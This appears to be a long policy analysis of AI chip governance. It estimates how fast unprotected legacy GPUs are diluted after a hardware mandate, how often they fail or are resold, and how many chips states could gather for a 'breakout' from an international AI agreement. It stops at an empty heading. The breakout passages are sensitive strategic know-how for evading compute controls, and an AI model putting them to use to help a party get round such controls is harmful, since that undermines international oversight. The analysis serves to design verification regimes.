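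If half of the chips added in the first year lack the protections, the effect is the same as a complete switch to protected chips about seven months late. If regulators need more than seven months to close such a leak in advance, they would do better to start on time and accept it. The same reasoning does not justify a permanent exemption. A permanent 10% leak is much better at first than a one-year delay, but after about three years it has added just as many legacy chips, and from then on it is worse.

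The comparison leaves out buyers who stock up on unprotected chips before the deadline. A longer delay would give them more time to do so.

### A check against Nvidia's older chips

New generations of chips have already reduced the share of older ones several times, as the formula describes. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated the installed computing power of each Nvidia generation up to the end of 2024. It divided Nvidia's data-centre revenue among chip models using a dataset of known AI clusters, then subtracted chips that had probably failed. By this estimate, total installed computing power grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2019.

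The Volta generation, which first appears in the data in 2017, is a good test case. Its installed capacity almost stopped growing after the third quarter of 2020, so that quarter can serve as a proxy for a cutover.

| Third quarter of | Volta capacity (10^20 operations a second) | Volta's share of Nvidia's total | Reference case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.0 | 95% | 100% |
| 2021 | 1.1 | 41% | 40% |
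| 2022 | 1.1 | 15% | 16% |
| 2023 | 0.8 | 7% | 6.4% |
| 2024 | 0.8 | 3% | 2.6% |

The close fit is partly a coincidence. Nvidia's total grew only about 1.7-fold between the third quarters of 2022 and 2023, well below the reference rate. Volta's share still fell as fast as in the reference case because Epoch's model, which assumes an average chip life of five years, also removed about a quarter of the Volta chips. Without those losses, the share in 2023 would have been about 9%. The split between generations is also uncertain, because the clusters dataset covers only around a fifth of Nvidia's sales. Still, Volta's share fell from 95% to 15% between 2020 and 2022 while its capacity rose slightly.

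Epoch also found that older generations tend to fall below half of the total about four years after their introduction. This is longer than the nine months in the reference case because it includes the years Nvidia goes on selling a generation after launch, while the nine months start when the old chips' capacity stops growing. Ampere, the generation after Volta, entered the data in 2020, and its capacity stopped growing in mid-2023. It fell below half about nine months later, in early 2024.

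The wording of a mandate affects how soon protected chips dilute the old ones. If the rule covers every chip shipped after a certain date, dilution starts on that date. If it covers only new designs and lets companies keep selling existing ones, a generation launched just before the rule takes effect could make up most of the world's compute for about four years, and the number of those chips would grow for most of that time.

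If a mandate had taken effect at the end of 2023, the legacy stock would have been the 1.6 million H100-equivalents sold by then, by Epoch's sales figures. Its share would have fallen to about 23% after one year, 8% after two years and 3% today, faster than in the reference case because of the unusual growth in 2024 and 2025. Apart from any that had failed, all 1.6 million would still exist, four times the larger stock in the earlier breakout example. If a party could gather and link them all and run them at 40% of peak speed, they would perform the 10^25 operations in the EU's threshold in a little over two hours.

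## How fast old chips fail, retire or get resold

The calculations so far mostly assume that legacy capacity stays fixed after the cutover, but some chips will break, and owners will unplug others to make room for newer ones. Failure and destruction reduce the compute available for a breakout, but retirement from commercial service does not, because a working chip in a warehouse or a second owner's data centre can still train a forbidden model. Many estimates of how long AI chips last mix failure with retirement, so they understate how long the legacy stock lasts.

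The Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee shows the difference. It entered service in 2012 with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs, thousands of which failed over the next seven years. The laboratory shut Titan down in August 2019 to make room for its next machine, Frontier, according to OLCF, the laboratory's computing facility. The GPUs still running at shutdown could have kept working. Staff from Cray, the manufacturer, took Titan apart and recycled its electronics over the following weeks, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *A long-running supercomputer with tremendous impact*.

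### How long Titan's GPUs lasted

Titan also provides some of the best public data on how GPUs fail over many years. Staff recorded each GPU's location, how long it was in service and whether it failed. In 2020 George Ostrouchov and colleagues at Oak Ridge applied survival analysis to these records. Medical researchers use this method to estimate how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a study. Similarly, a GPU that was still working when Oak Ridge removed it counts as having lasted at least until then.

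*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) examines the 19,319 GPUs installed before 2016. About 22% had a recorded failure. In 3,093 cases the GPU detected a memory error it could not correct, and in 1,127 cases it lost its connection to the host processor.

Few of these failures came early. Disconnections and the first wave of memory errors both peaked at an age of about 3.5 years. In the model that Min and colleagues fitted to the disconnections, the risk rises with roughly the fourth power of age, so a four-year-old GPU is about 16 times as likely to disconnect in the next month as a two-year-old one. The main cause appears to have been a specific defect, a resistor on the GPU boards that corroded. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, a summary of the 2020 study, attributes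 the failures that began in 2016 to this corrosion. Few of the GPUs installed from 2016 onward failed, although they had less time to do so.

Cooling made a large difference. Each cabinet held three stacked cages of GPUs, and cold air entered from below. GPUs in the warm top cage failed sooner than those in the bottom one. *SSH-Net* (2026), a later analysis of the same data, confirms this pattern for both types of failure. Goedecke, in the blog post *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, reads the survival curves for the bottom cage as showing that more than 95% of GPUs survived three years. After six years, survival was above 90% in the best positions and above 60% in the worst, which implies average losses of less than 2% and about 8% a year.

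The curves could be too optimistic. Oak Ridge replaced about half of Titan's GPUs after failures rose in 2015, according to *GPU age-aware scheduling to improve the reliability of leadership jobs on titan*. Survival analysis can allow for early removals, but the result is reliable only if the removed GPUs were no likelier to fail than the rest. On the other hand, a recorded failure often, but not always, led to a replacement, so some of the 22% may have returned to service.

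### From Meta's interruptions to an annual failure rate

Modern accelerators draw much more power than Titan's GPUs did, so they may wear out faster. The most quoted failure rate for them, 9% a year, comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days the job stopped 466 times, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the project. Of these interruptions, 47 were planned and 419 were not. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the unplanned ones and the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory caused 72, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*. The annual rate is therefore:

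(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 = 9.1%

TrendForce's *Datacenter GPUs May Have an Astonishingly Short Lifespan* (2024), which relays a report by Tom's Hardware, gives a GPU failure rate of 27% over three years. An annual failure rate of 9% compounds to about 25%, because each year's 9% applies only to the chips still working.

This calculation treats every interruption as the permanent loss of one GPU, but an interruption only means that the job stopped. One bad GPU can stop a job several times, and many GPUs work again after a restart. For instance, when part of a GPU's memory fails, the driver can often block off the damaged region and leave the rest in use.

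*Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites two estimates of how often a restart fixes a failure. ByteDance resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large training jobs by restarting on the same hardware, while a study of a 256-GPU system put the share at 73%. Both estimates cover failures of all kinds, but if they also held for Meta's GPU faults, the 9% would fall to about 7% or 2.5%, respectively. Other faults clear after a reset. Staff on the Delta supercomputer reset the whole node, and the system lost only 320 GPU-hours of useful computing to GPU errors in total, according to *Story of Two GPUs* (2025).

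Meta has since published data from a larger job. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on about 32,000 GPUs. GPU memory and faulty GPU computation caused 205 of the 678 interruptions listed. If each server holds eight GPUs, these two causes account for faults in about 3% of GPUs a year. The rate would rise to 5% if it included all faults in devices on the servers' PCIe connections, a separate category that contains some GPU faults.

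The lower rate is partly due to how Meta runs its clusters. Meta credits the drop in GPU computation faults to fixing specific problems and aggressively isolating malfunctioning GPUs, which can't interrupt a job once they are removed from it. Salpekar and colleagues also expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, which is nearly three times as many failures per server as in the smaller job. If GPUs caused the same share of those failures, the rate would return to about 9%.

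*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a worse case at IBM, which reported that 2 to 5% of hardware failed each month and that many failures required repair by the vendor. A party that had just broken an agreement might get no repairs, because the vendor could be in a country that was trying to stop the breakout. The party would then permanently lose some chips that a cloud company would have back in service in a few weeks.

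### The claim that AI chips last three years at most

A much shorter lifetime estimate, one to three years, is also widely repeated. If it were correct, the whole legacy stock would wear out within three years of the cutover without any further policy. Kshirsagar's *Lifespan of AI Chips* says technical analyses have converged on this range, but its evidence for physical wear is the opinion of one unnamed Google architect. TrendForce's article also relies on an unnamed Alphabet architect.

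The architect thought that a GPU under constant heavy use would last "three years at most". Goedecke traced this opinion to a screenshot that an anonymous technology investor posted on Twitter. The opinion probably came from an interview for Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders to answer investors' questions. The quoted passage contains no failure data.

Operators have described much longer lives. Matt Garman, chief executive of Amazon Web Services (AWS), said at Cisco's AI Summit on 3 February 2026 that AWS had never retired a server with A100 GPUs and that its A100s were sold out, according to Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026). Nvidia began making the A100 in 2020, so the oldest of those servers could have been more than five years old. Google is still running seven- to eight-year-old TPUs at full utilisation, according to a note by the research firm Alpine Macro cited in *What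 happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025).

Neither statement gives a failure rate, but together they make losses of a few percent a year far more likely than a three-year limit. If chips lasted three years at most, Google would have no eight-year-old TPUs to run, and AWS would have had to replace the GPUs in its oldest servers at least once. AWS could have done that, and Google's surviving TPUs may be a small part of the original number. Cloud companies also benefit when investors believe that their hardware lasts.

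Kshirsagar also argues that chips become obsolete. Nvidia's GB200 runs AI models four to five times as fast as the H100, so a company with older chips may struggle to compete. This gives the company a good reason to retire those chips, but they still work afterward.

### How scarcity delays retirement

An owner usually retires a working chip when a newer one would make better use of the same power and space. Goedecke gives the example of the B100, which reportedly draws twice as much power as an A100 and does five times as much work. A data centre with a fixed power supply could therefore get 2.5 times as much computing by replacing its A100s with B100s. Replacement makes less sense if the owner has power to spare, and it is impossible if no new chips are available.

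Power was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), but by May 2026 chip supply had become the tighter one. The price of computing normally falls as better chips arrive, but with chips scarce, renting an H100 cost more in 2026 than several years earlier. Meta said it would extend the planned life of some older data centres because it could not get new servers fast enough. The chief executive of SK Hynix, a leading memory maker, has said the memory shortage could last until 2030.

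Accounting lifetimes, the number of years over which companies spread a server's cost in their accounts, are a weaker guide to retirement. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) lists six years for Google, Microsoft and the cloud company CoreWeave, five for Lambda and four for Nebius. In its forecast, a typical GPU spends its first two years training models, the next two answering users' requests, and years five and six on batch work that can wait.

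The investor Michael Burry argues that such long lifetimes inflate profits, and estimates that large technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He may be right about the profits, but even if companies wrote chips off sooner, they could keep using them as long as the chips earned more than they cost to run.

### Why a mandate would keep old chips in use

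A mandate would give owners a reason to keep legacy chips longer. The economist Howard Gruenspecht described this effect in 1982 for American car-emission standards. Stricter standards made new cars more expensive but did not apply to old ones, so drivers kept their older, dirtier cars longer, and total emissions could rise for some years. In 2006 the environmental economist Robert Stavins argued more broadly that exempting old equipment, including power plants, from new rules slows its replacement.

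How long a mandate delays the retirement of old chips depends on how much it raises the price of new computing. To use invented prices, suppose an old chip earns $2 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run, and its rental price falls because a dollar spent on new chips buys 30% more computing each year. The old chip would stop covering its running costs after about 2.6 years. If the mandate made new computing 10% more expensive, the chip's owner could charge 10% more, and the chip would stay profitable for 3 years. With a 50% increase, it would stay profitable for 4.2 years.

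Governance features might add little to the cost of making a chip, but buyers who want to avoid them could raise the price of older chips without them by more than that. A company that fears losing its licence in a diplomatic dispute would pay more for a chip that no foreign government can switch off, and so would a government that wants to keep a breakout possible. A cap on production would raise the price further by making all chips scarce.

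The comparison with cars is imperfect because a scrapped car stops emitting, while a retired chip remains available for a breakout unless someone destroys it. Keeping legacy chips in service makes a breakout easier mainly because they stay installed, powered and connected to one another, so a party could redirect them within days. Fewer of them also reach a recycler.

### Adding failures to the legacy share

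If a fraction d of legacy chips fails each year, the capacity left after t years is (1 − d)^t. At 9% a year, three years leave 0.91^3, or 75%. By then the reference case has added protected chips worth 14.6 times the original stock, so:

legacy share after 3 years = 0.75 / (14.6 + 0.75) = 4.9%

Without failures, the legacy share would be 6.4%. The calculation assumes that protected chips don't fail. If they also failed at 9% a year, the legacy share would be a little over 5%.

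The table applies other loss rates to the reference case. Its rows are illustrations, and the last two assume that nobody repairs anything.

| Loss rate | Legacy capacity after 3 years | Legacy capacity after 5 years | Legacy share after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | 100% | 100% | 6.4% |
| 3% a year (Meta's 32,000-GPU job) | 91% | 86% | 5.9% |
| 9% a year (Llama 3 training) | 75% | 62% | 4.9% |
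| 2% a month (IBM's low figure) | 48% | 30% | 3.2% |
| 5% a month (IBM's high figure) | 16% | 5% | 1.1% |

At a loss rate of 9% a year, the legacy stock takes more than seven years to halve, while dilution by new chips halves its share of total compute in nine months. A stock of 50 million H100-equivalents would still be about 38 million after three years. In the earlier example of a six-month breakout, losing a quarter of the chips would extend the project to eight months.

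Even a small amount of production outside the mandate could cancel these losses. If a manufacturer with 3.5% of new capacity ignored the mandate, as in the Huawei example, its output would bring the legacy stock back to its starting level after about two years, even if 9% of chips failed each year.

During a production halt, the world's compute would shrink only through chip failures and deliberate destruction. If 9% of chips failed each year, total capacity would fall to 75% of its starting level in three years.

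Real losses may be less steady than in the formula. With 2.5-fold annual growth, three-fifths of legacy capacity would be less than a year old at the cutover. If those chips had a defect like the one in Titan's resistors, most of the failures would come around three years after the cutover, and legacy capacity would barely fall before then. Treaty drafters could not know in advance whether the chips had such a defect.

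### Storage, spare parts and resale

These failure rates all describe chips in use. On Titan, GPU failures rose with heat and heavier use, so chips that sit switched off in clean, dry storage should last longer. A company would rarely store chips that it could rent out at high prices, but a government preparing for a breakout might accept the lost income to keep its chips hidden.

Failures during the breakout would be manageable. At a 9% annual failure rate, a six-month training run would lose less than 5% of its GPUs. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a 480-GPU cluster that had hardware problems almost every week. The team running it kept four spare nodes for the 60 in use, or about 7%. Each time it swapped one in, it restarted training from a recent checkpoint.

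A party could also collect spare parts from broken servers. An eight-GPU server that failed because one GPU died may still contain seven good ones, along with usable memory, power supplies and network cards. Inspectors who counted only working servers would miss these parts.

Resale moves chips between owners without changing the world total. Some sales go through manufacturers. Cray took back old hardware from laboratories that upgraded their supercomputers and gave them credit for it, according to AnandTech's *Inside the Titan Supercomputer*. Other sales are illegal, and Ma reports that Alpine Macro expects the black market to keep making up China's shortfall in AI chips.

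Resale can therefore bring one party closer to a breakout even as the total legacy stock shrinks. Suppose 9% of a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents failed in a year, a loss of 4.5 million. A single buyer who acquired 1% of the stock that year would still gain 500,000, which is more than the larger stockpile in the earlier breakout example.

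## What ageing chips can still do for frontier AI

Most legacy chips will still work years after the cutover, but they may run newer models much worse than their raw speed suggests. H100-equivalents measure only peak 8-bit speed. Training or running a large model also depends on how much memory the chips have, how fast they can read it, how many of them share a fast connection, how few bits they can use per number and how much power they draw.

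These properties have improved at very different rates. The table compares three Nvidia chips released in 2020, 2022 and 2025, using Nvidia's published specifications. The GB300 is a version of the B300 that Nvidia sells in racks of 72. The first four rows show what it takes to supply one H100-equivalent and what comes with it.

| | A100 | H100 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips per H100-equivalent | 3.2 | 1 | 0.4 |
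| Memory per H100-equivalent | 250 GB | 80 GB | 115 GB |
| Memory bandwidth per H100-equivalent | 6.5 TB/s | 3.4 TB/s | 3.2 TB/s |
| Chip power per H100-equivalent | 1,300 W | 700 W | 560 W |
| Chips in one fast-linked group | 8 | 8 | 72 |
| Lowest precision for training | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |

The A100 has more memory relative to its speed than either of its successors. This fits an older pattern that Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found, in which computing speed doubled about every 2.3 years, while memory size and bandwidth doubled about every four. The A100's main disadvantages are its power draw, its precision and the small size of its linked groups. A group of eight A100s or H100s has 640 GB of memory, while a GB300 rack has about 20,000 GB.

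### Why running a large model is harder on old chips than training one

A language model processes its prompt in one pass, and arithmetic speed limits this step, according to Baseten, a company that runs models for customers. The model then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chips must read from memory the parameters in use, which are numbers the model learned in training. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token. At 8 bits each, those parameters take up 49 GB, an amount that an H100 could read from memory about 68 times a second at its full bandwidth.

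Operators spread this cost by serving many requests together, but each request also needs memory for its own context, the text the model has processed so far. At 4 bits per parameter, DeepSeek V4 Pro takes up about 800 GB, which is too much for a server with eight H100s. A server with eight B200s has about 700 GB left for context and one with eight B300s has about 1,500 GB, so 50% more total memory leaves about twice as much room. Tests in *AgentX*, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, showed a similar ratio (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026). The B300 server could hold about 43 million tokens of context in fast memory, and the B200 server 22 million.

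Larger models have to be split across more chips, which exchange results for every token. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, doesn't fit on one B200 server. Quilici and colleagues found that Hopper chips run it poorly, partly because nobody has concentrated on tuning the software for them.

Halving numerical precision, measured in bits, generally doubles a chip's operations per second, according to Baseten, and halves the memory that the parameters occupy. An older chip can store parameters at 4 bits and convert them to a higher precision before each calculation, which saves memory but does not speed up the arithmetic.

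Training a large model takes more memory than running it, but that memory can be spread across more chips. At about 16 bytes per parameter, a common allowance for the parameters and the optimizer's records, a model the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro needs about 26,000 GB. That would fill 320 H100s, and a frontier run uses tens of thousands. The chips must exchange results constantly, but engineers can schedule much of that traffic to overlap with computation, since no user is waiting for an answer. Linking chips only in small groups therefore usually slows training less than it slows running large models.

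### How far old chips fall behind on agents

Agents are AI systems that work through long tasks with tools such as a code editor. They add the result of each step to their context, which can grow beyond 100,000 tokens, so they depend heavily on memory and the links between chips.

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) introduces Li's Inference Performance Index, which gives the GB300 about 25 times the H100's capacity for running agents. The GB300's 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times the H100's, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), so its advantage per H100-equivalent is about tenfold. Linking 72 chips instead of eight accounts for a factor of about 1.9. Most of the remaining factor of five probably comes from larger memory and lower precision.

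These are modelled figures, but tests also show a large gap. For *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (June 2026), the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis replayed recorded coding sessions and added simultaneous agents until a system missed its speed target. Forkast reported that, with a target of 20 tokens a second for each agent, the GB300 system supported 91,507 agents per megawatt, about 20 times as many as the H200. The H200 is a Hopper chip with more memory than the H100. The power figure covers only the chips and their memory, not cooling or networking.

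The comparison somewhat favours the newer chips because Nvidia tuned the Blackwell systems itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and warned that it might have more room to improve. AMD's MI355X, which Artificial Analysis also set up, supported only 3,551 agents per megawatt, compared with an implied figure of about 4,600 for the older H200. Tuning and software therefore probably account for a good part of these differences.

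Nvidia's own figures vary even more. Nvidia cites the 20-fold result from the June test. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, a post on Nvidia's blog, gives the GB300 an advantage of up to 15-fold over Hopper. TechBriefly's *Nvidia reports 50x throughput gain for Blackwell Ultra in agentic AI push* (2026) relays a claim of up to 50-fold for work that needs fast responses. Koparkar also claims a further gain of up to 30-fold for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next system, but SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed that result when the post appeared in August.

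| Newer chip and older chip | Measure | Gain | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 and H100 | Peak 8-bit speed per chip | 2.5 | Specification |
| GB300 and H100 | Agent capacity per chip | 25 | Independent estimate |
| B300 and H100 | Throughput per dollar, Qwen3.5 model | 12 | Independent test |
| GB300 and H200 | Agents per megawatt | About 20 | Independent test, GB300 tuned by vendor |
| GB300 and Hopper | Agent throughput per megawatt | Up to 15 | Vendor |
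| GB300 and Hopper | Fast-response throughput per megawatt | Up to 50 | Vendor |
| Vera Rubin and GB300 | Agent throughput per megawatt | Up to 30 | Vendor |

The gap also depends on the workload. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that agent workloads differ substantially in how much memory and bandwidth they need per unit of computing. Quilici and colleagues found that the H200 was competitive with the B200 per dollar when it served few requests at once, but fell behind under heavy load, where it ran short of memory.

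### How long chip designs stay in frontier training

Epoch AI has measured the "frontier lifespan" of commercial chip designs, the time from a design's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. A model counted as frontier if it ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it was published. Five designs at least as new as Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, had a median lifespan of 3.9 years and a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. The median for seven older designs was 2.6 years.

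The study treats a chip design as finished if no frontier model trained on it has appeared for seven months, and excludes designs that don't meet this test. Epoch chose this cutoff because 95% of the gaps between successive frontier models on the same design were seven months or shorter.

Excluding designs still in use probably makes the median too low, because those designs may turn out to have the longest lives. Survival analysis, which Oak Ridge applied to Titan's GPUs, would have kept them in the sample. Companies publish models weeks or months after training them, which causes a smaller error in the other direction. The sample has only five designs, so the median is just the lifespan of the middle one.

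If the same pattern held for Blackwell, which went on sale in the last quarter of 2024, its last frontier training run would appear in autumn 2028 at the median, or between early 2027 and spring 2029 across the full range. The H100 is already past the median. If the median applied strictly to every chip, nearly all of Nvidia's current stock would be irrelevant to frontier training within two years of a cutover at the end of 2026.

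But a chip's frontier lifespan only shows when companies stop choosing it for their largest projects, and they can still use it for smaller ones. Epoch repeated the analysis for the much broader group of "notable" models. The median lifespan across nine designs fell to 2.1 years because the sample included several unpopular chips, but developers were still training notable models on one design 6.5 years after its release.

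### A discount for training and for running agents

A discount factor can be used to adjust the legacy share for these differences. It is the useful work from one H100-equivalent of legacy chips, divided by the average for one H100-equivalent across all chips in the world. A factor of 50% means that legacy chips do half as much useful work as the world average for the same raw speed.

Li found that agent capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold, so the average H100-equivalent became 4.6 / 2.6 = 1.77 times as useful for agents. Chips already installed at the start of the year would then be worth 1 / 1.77, or 57%, of the new average. If the same improvement happened every year, this factor would fall to 32% after two years, 18% after three and 10% after four.

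The improvement may not repeat, because it came in a year when companies were replacing Hopper servers with Blackwell racks, and the jump from eight linked chips to 72 could be hard to match. If the improvement happened only once, the factor would stay at 57%. Nvidia's claims for Vera Rubin suggest another large gain, though those claims are about work per megawatt.

The discount for training rests on an assumption that, four years after the cutover, new chips train at half the lowest precision legacy chips support, and so do twice as much work per H100-equivalent. Spreading that change evenly gives legacy chips discount factors of 84%, 71%, 59% and 50% for years one to four. This may be too harsh on Blackwell chips, which already support 4-bit arithmetic.

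Multiplying these factors by the legacy share in the reference case gives the adjusted shares below, which are illustrations and leave out chip failures.

| Legacy share after | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 40% | 16% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Training | 34% | 11% | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| Running agents, one-time improvement | 23% | 9% | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| Running agents, improvement every year | 23% | 5% | 1.2% | 0.3% |

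Without a discount, the legacy share falls below 10% after two and a half years. The discount for training shortens this to about two years, and the discount for agents shortens it to just over a year and a half if the improvement continues.

Many training runs would have a discount between these two. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from their scores. Generating those attempts is much the same work as running agents, so the more a training run relies on reinforcement learning, the closer its discount comes to the one for agents.

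Discounting older chips lowers the legacy share only because new chips have improved. That improvement matters to a company whose competitors have the new chips, but it matters to a government planning a breakout only if the government's target changes or the old chips cannot do the job at all.

### Commercial and strategic obsolescence

A chip is commercially obsolete when its owner could earn more by replacing it, and strategically obsolete when it no longer gives a party a useful way to break out. People who expect old chips to stop mattering within a few years often infer strategic obsolescence from commercial obsolescence.

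Commercial pressure to replace older chips builds quickly. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 2.5 times as much performance at the end of 2025 as in early 2023. The Decoder reported that the H100 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue by January 2026. But the H100's rising rental price shows that demand for using it remained strong long after buyers had turned to newer chips.

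Commercial obsolescence may matter little to a state, as a rough calculation shows. As of mid-2026, the largest known training run took about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI. The table shows what it would take to repeat that run on 100,000 chips of each type. The table assumes that the chips reach 40% of their peak speed at the lowest precision they can train with, except for the GB300, which uses 8 bits. It also assumes that the rest of the data centre doubles the power draw and that electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

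| 100,000 chips | Training time | Electricity used | Electricity cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 29 days | 190 GWh | $19 million |
| H100 | 72 days | 240 GWh | $24 million |
| A100 | 15 months | 890 GWh | $89 million |

The A100s would use over four times as much electricity as the GB300s. A cloud company could not sell computing at that cost if its competitors had GB300s, but an extra $70 million would hardly deter a government that considered the project vital. The project would need about 80 megawatts. Epoch's sales estimates imply that Nvidia has sold about a million A100-generation chips since 2022, so 100,000 A100s would be about a tenth of them.

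The length of the run is a more serious drawback, because a 15-month run gives other countries a year longer to discover the project and respond than a 72-day run would. The A100s might also fall short of 40% of peak speed on a model designed for large linked groups of chips.

Old chips are at a much greater disadvantage in running a model than in training one. Li estimates that 100,000 H100s could run only as many agents as 4,000 GB300s. That might be enough for a state that wanted a few thousand agents to look for software vulnerabilities, but it would severely handicap one that wanted millions of agents to do its research.

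A determined state could reduce this handicap. Agents working overnight on a research problem don't need the fast responses that commercial tests require. When a chip's own memory is full, operators can keep context in ordinary server memory or on solid-state drives, both of which are slower. Nexithon Technologies reports that the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius got 3.7 times as much output per GPU-hour from a B300 server this way. Both companies sell related products, but the test suggests that cheap equipment can partly make up for scarce memory. Better software also helps. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026), another vendor's account, describes tuned B200s beating every comparable published GB300 system.

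The state would have to tune more of the software itself as the chips aged, because Nvidia and open-source developers mostly tune theirs for hardware that customers are buying, as the poor support for Kimi K3 on Hopper shows. A party with few skilled engineers could find its old chips much less useful than their specifications suggest.

Whether old chips become strategically obsolete also depends on what the agreement allows. If it freezes the frontier, 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations in 72 days in any later year, as long as enough of them still work. If it lets the frontier advance under supervision, the same chips would fall behind. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, the chips would need about a year to match a frontier run after one year of growth, and about five years after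 two years of growth. They could still repeat the original run in 72 days, so their strategic value would depend on whether that older model was still dangerous.

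## Who holds the old chips and how many could be gathered

Repeating today's largest known training run in 72 days would take about 100,000 H100s. The legacy stock at the end of 2026 would be roughly 500 times as large, but no single party could use all of it, because the chips belong to many companies in many countries. A state that openly left the agreement could take over every legacy chip on its territory, while a secret project could use only the chips that others had lost track of, which are far fewer.

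### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had the most, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, and nearly 4 million of that came from its own TPUs (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026). Chinese companies held just over 5% of the world total, not counting smuggled chips.

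The remaining 23% or so belonged to xAI (now part of SpaceX), smaller cloud companies, research laboratories and other businesses. Some of these chips went to "sovereign AI" projects, Nvidia's term for computing investments backed by governments outside the United States. Such projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, according to Epoch AI, but companies rather than states appear to own most of them.

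OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in these figures because they rent nearly all their computing from cloud companies. To gather legacy chips, the US government would have to give orders to their owners, and orders to five companies would probably cover most of the chips in the country.

### Where the chips are

Which chips a state could seize depends on where they are, and ownership data do not show this. US companies run data centres abroad, and Chinese companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba use large numbers of US chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, according to AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025).

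Customs records give a better picture of where the chips are. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. For a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents, those shares would put 36 million in the United States, 5 million in China and 9 million in the rest of the world. The US share is close to the five companies' 71% but covers different chips. It includes chips that xAI and smaller cloud companies have in the United States and excludes those the five companies have abroad.

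The two datasets' figures for China differ by a factor of almost two, mostly because of smuggling. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025.

| Source of China's chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Huawei | 0.7 million |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 0.66 million |
| Nvidia H20, bought legally | 0.22 million |
| Other legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 0.2 million |
| Total | 1.8 million |

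The total, about 9% of the world's stock at the time, could be too low. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat public data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound because coverage is limited and China discloses little.

H100-equivalents also undervalue the H20. Nvidia cut its arithmetic speed but left it with very high memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes an H20 as arguably more powerful than an H100 for running models. For that purpose, China's 1.5 million H20s might be worth more than a million H100s. Huawei's chips are probably worth less than their rating in H100-equivalents because, according to AI Frontiers, they are less reliable and their software is less mature.

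China's share of the world's stock probably fell in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia this year. If Nvidia supplied 20 million of the year's 33 million new H100-equivalents, Huawei added at most 0.8 million. IFP, a Washington think tank, says Nvidia had built about 250,000 H200s by early March, mainly to meet Chinese demand. Each counts as one H100-equivalent because it has the same 8-bit speed as an H100. If all of these reached China and smugglers brought in about half a million H100-equivalents, as they did in 2025, China would now have 3.3 million. Allowing another 0.7 million for the smaller Chinese makers that Epoch AI leaves out gives 4 million, or 8% of the world's stock.

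### What a state could take openly

The United States could begin an open breakout at a single site. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. The five largest known sites, all in the United States, together have 4.9 million, more than the estimate for all of China.

China's computing may be more scattered. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That works out at roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents. If China's other large sites are similar, a project using a million H100-equivalents would have to link ten of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that developers have had growing success with training spread over many smaller clusters. The slower links between sites would still slow training somewhat.

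Neither country could use its whole stock of chips on the first day, because 20% to 40% of it might still be awaiting installation. Each government would also have to decide how much ordinary computing to shut down, including cloud services that banks, hospitals and its own ministries use.

A state could seize any chips on its territory, including those owned by foreign companies. Chinese firms that rent chips in Malaysia would lose access to them in a breakout unless Malaysia cooperated, and US companies could lose their data centres in any country that turned against them. A country hosting only 1% of the world's stock would have 500,000 H100-equivalents.

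### How many chips nobody has traced

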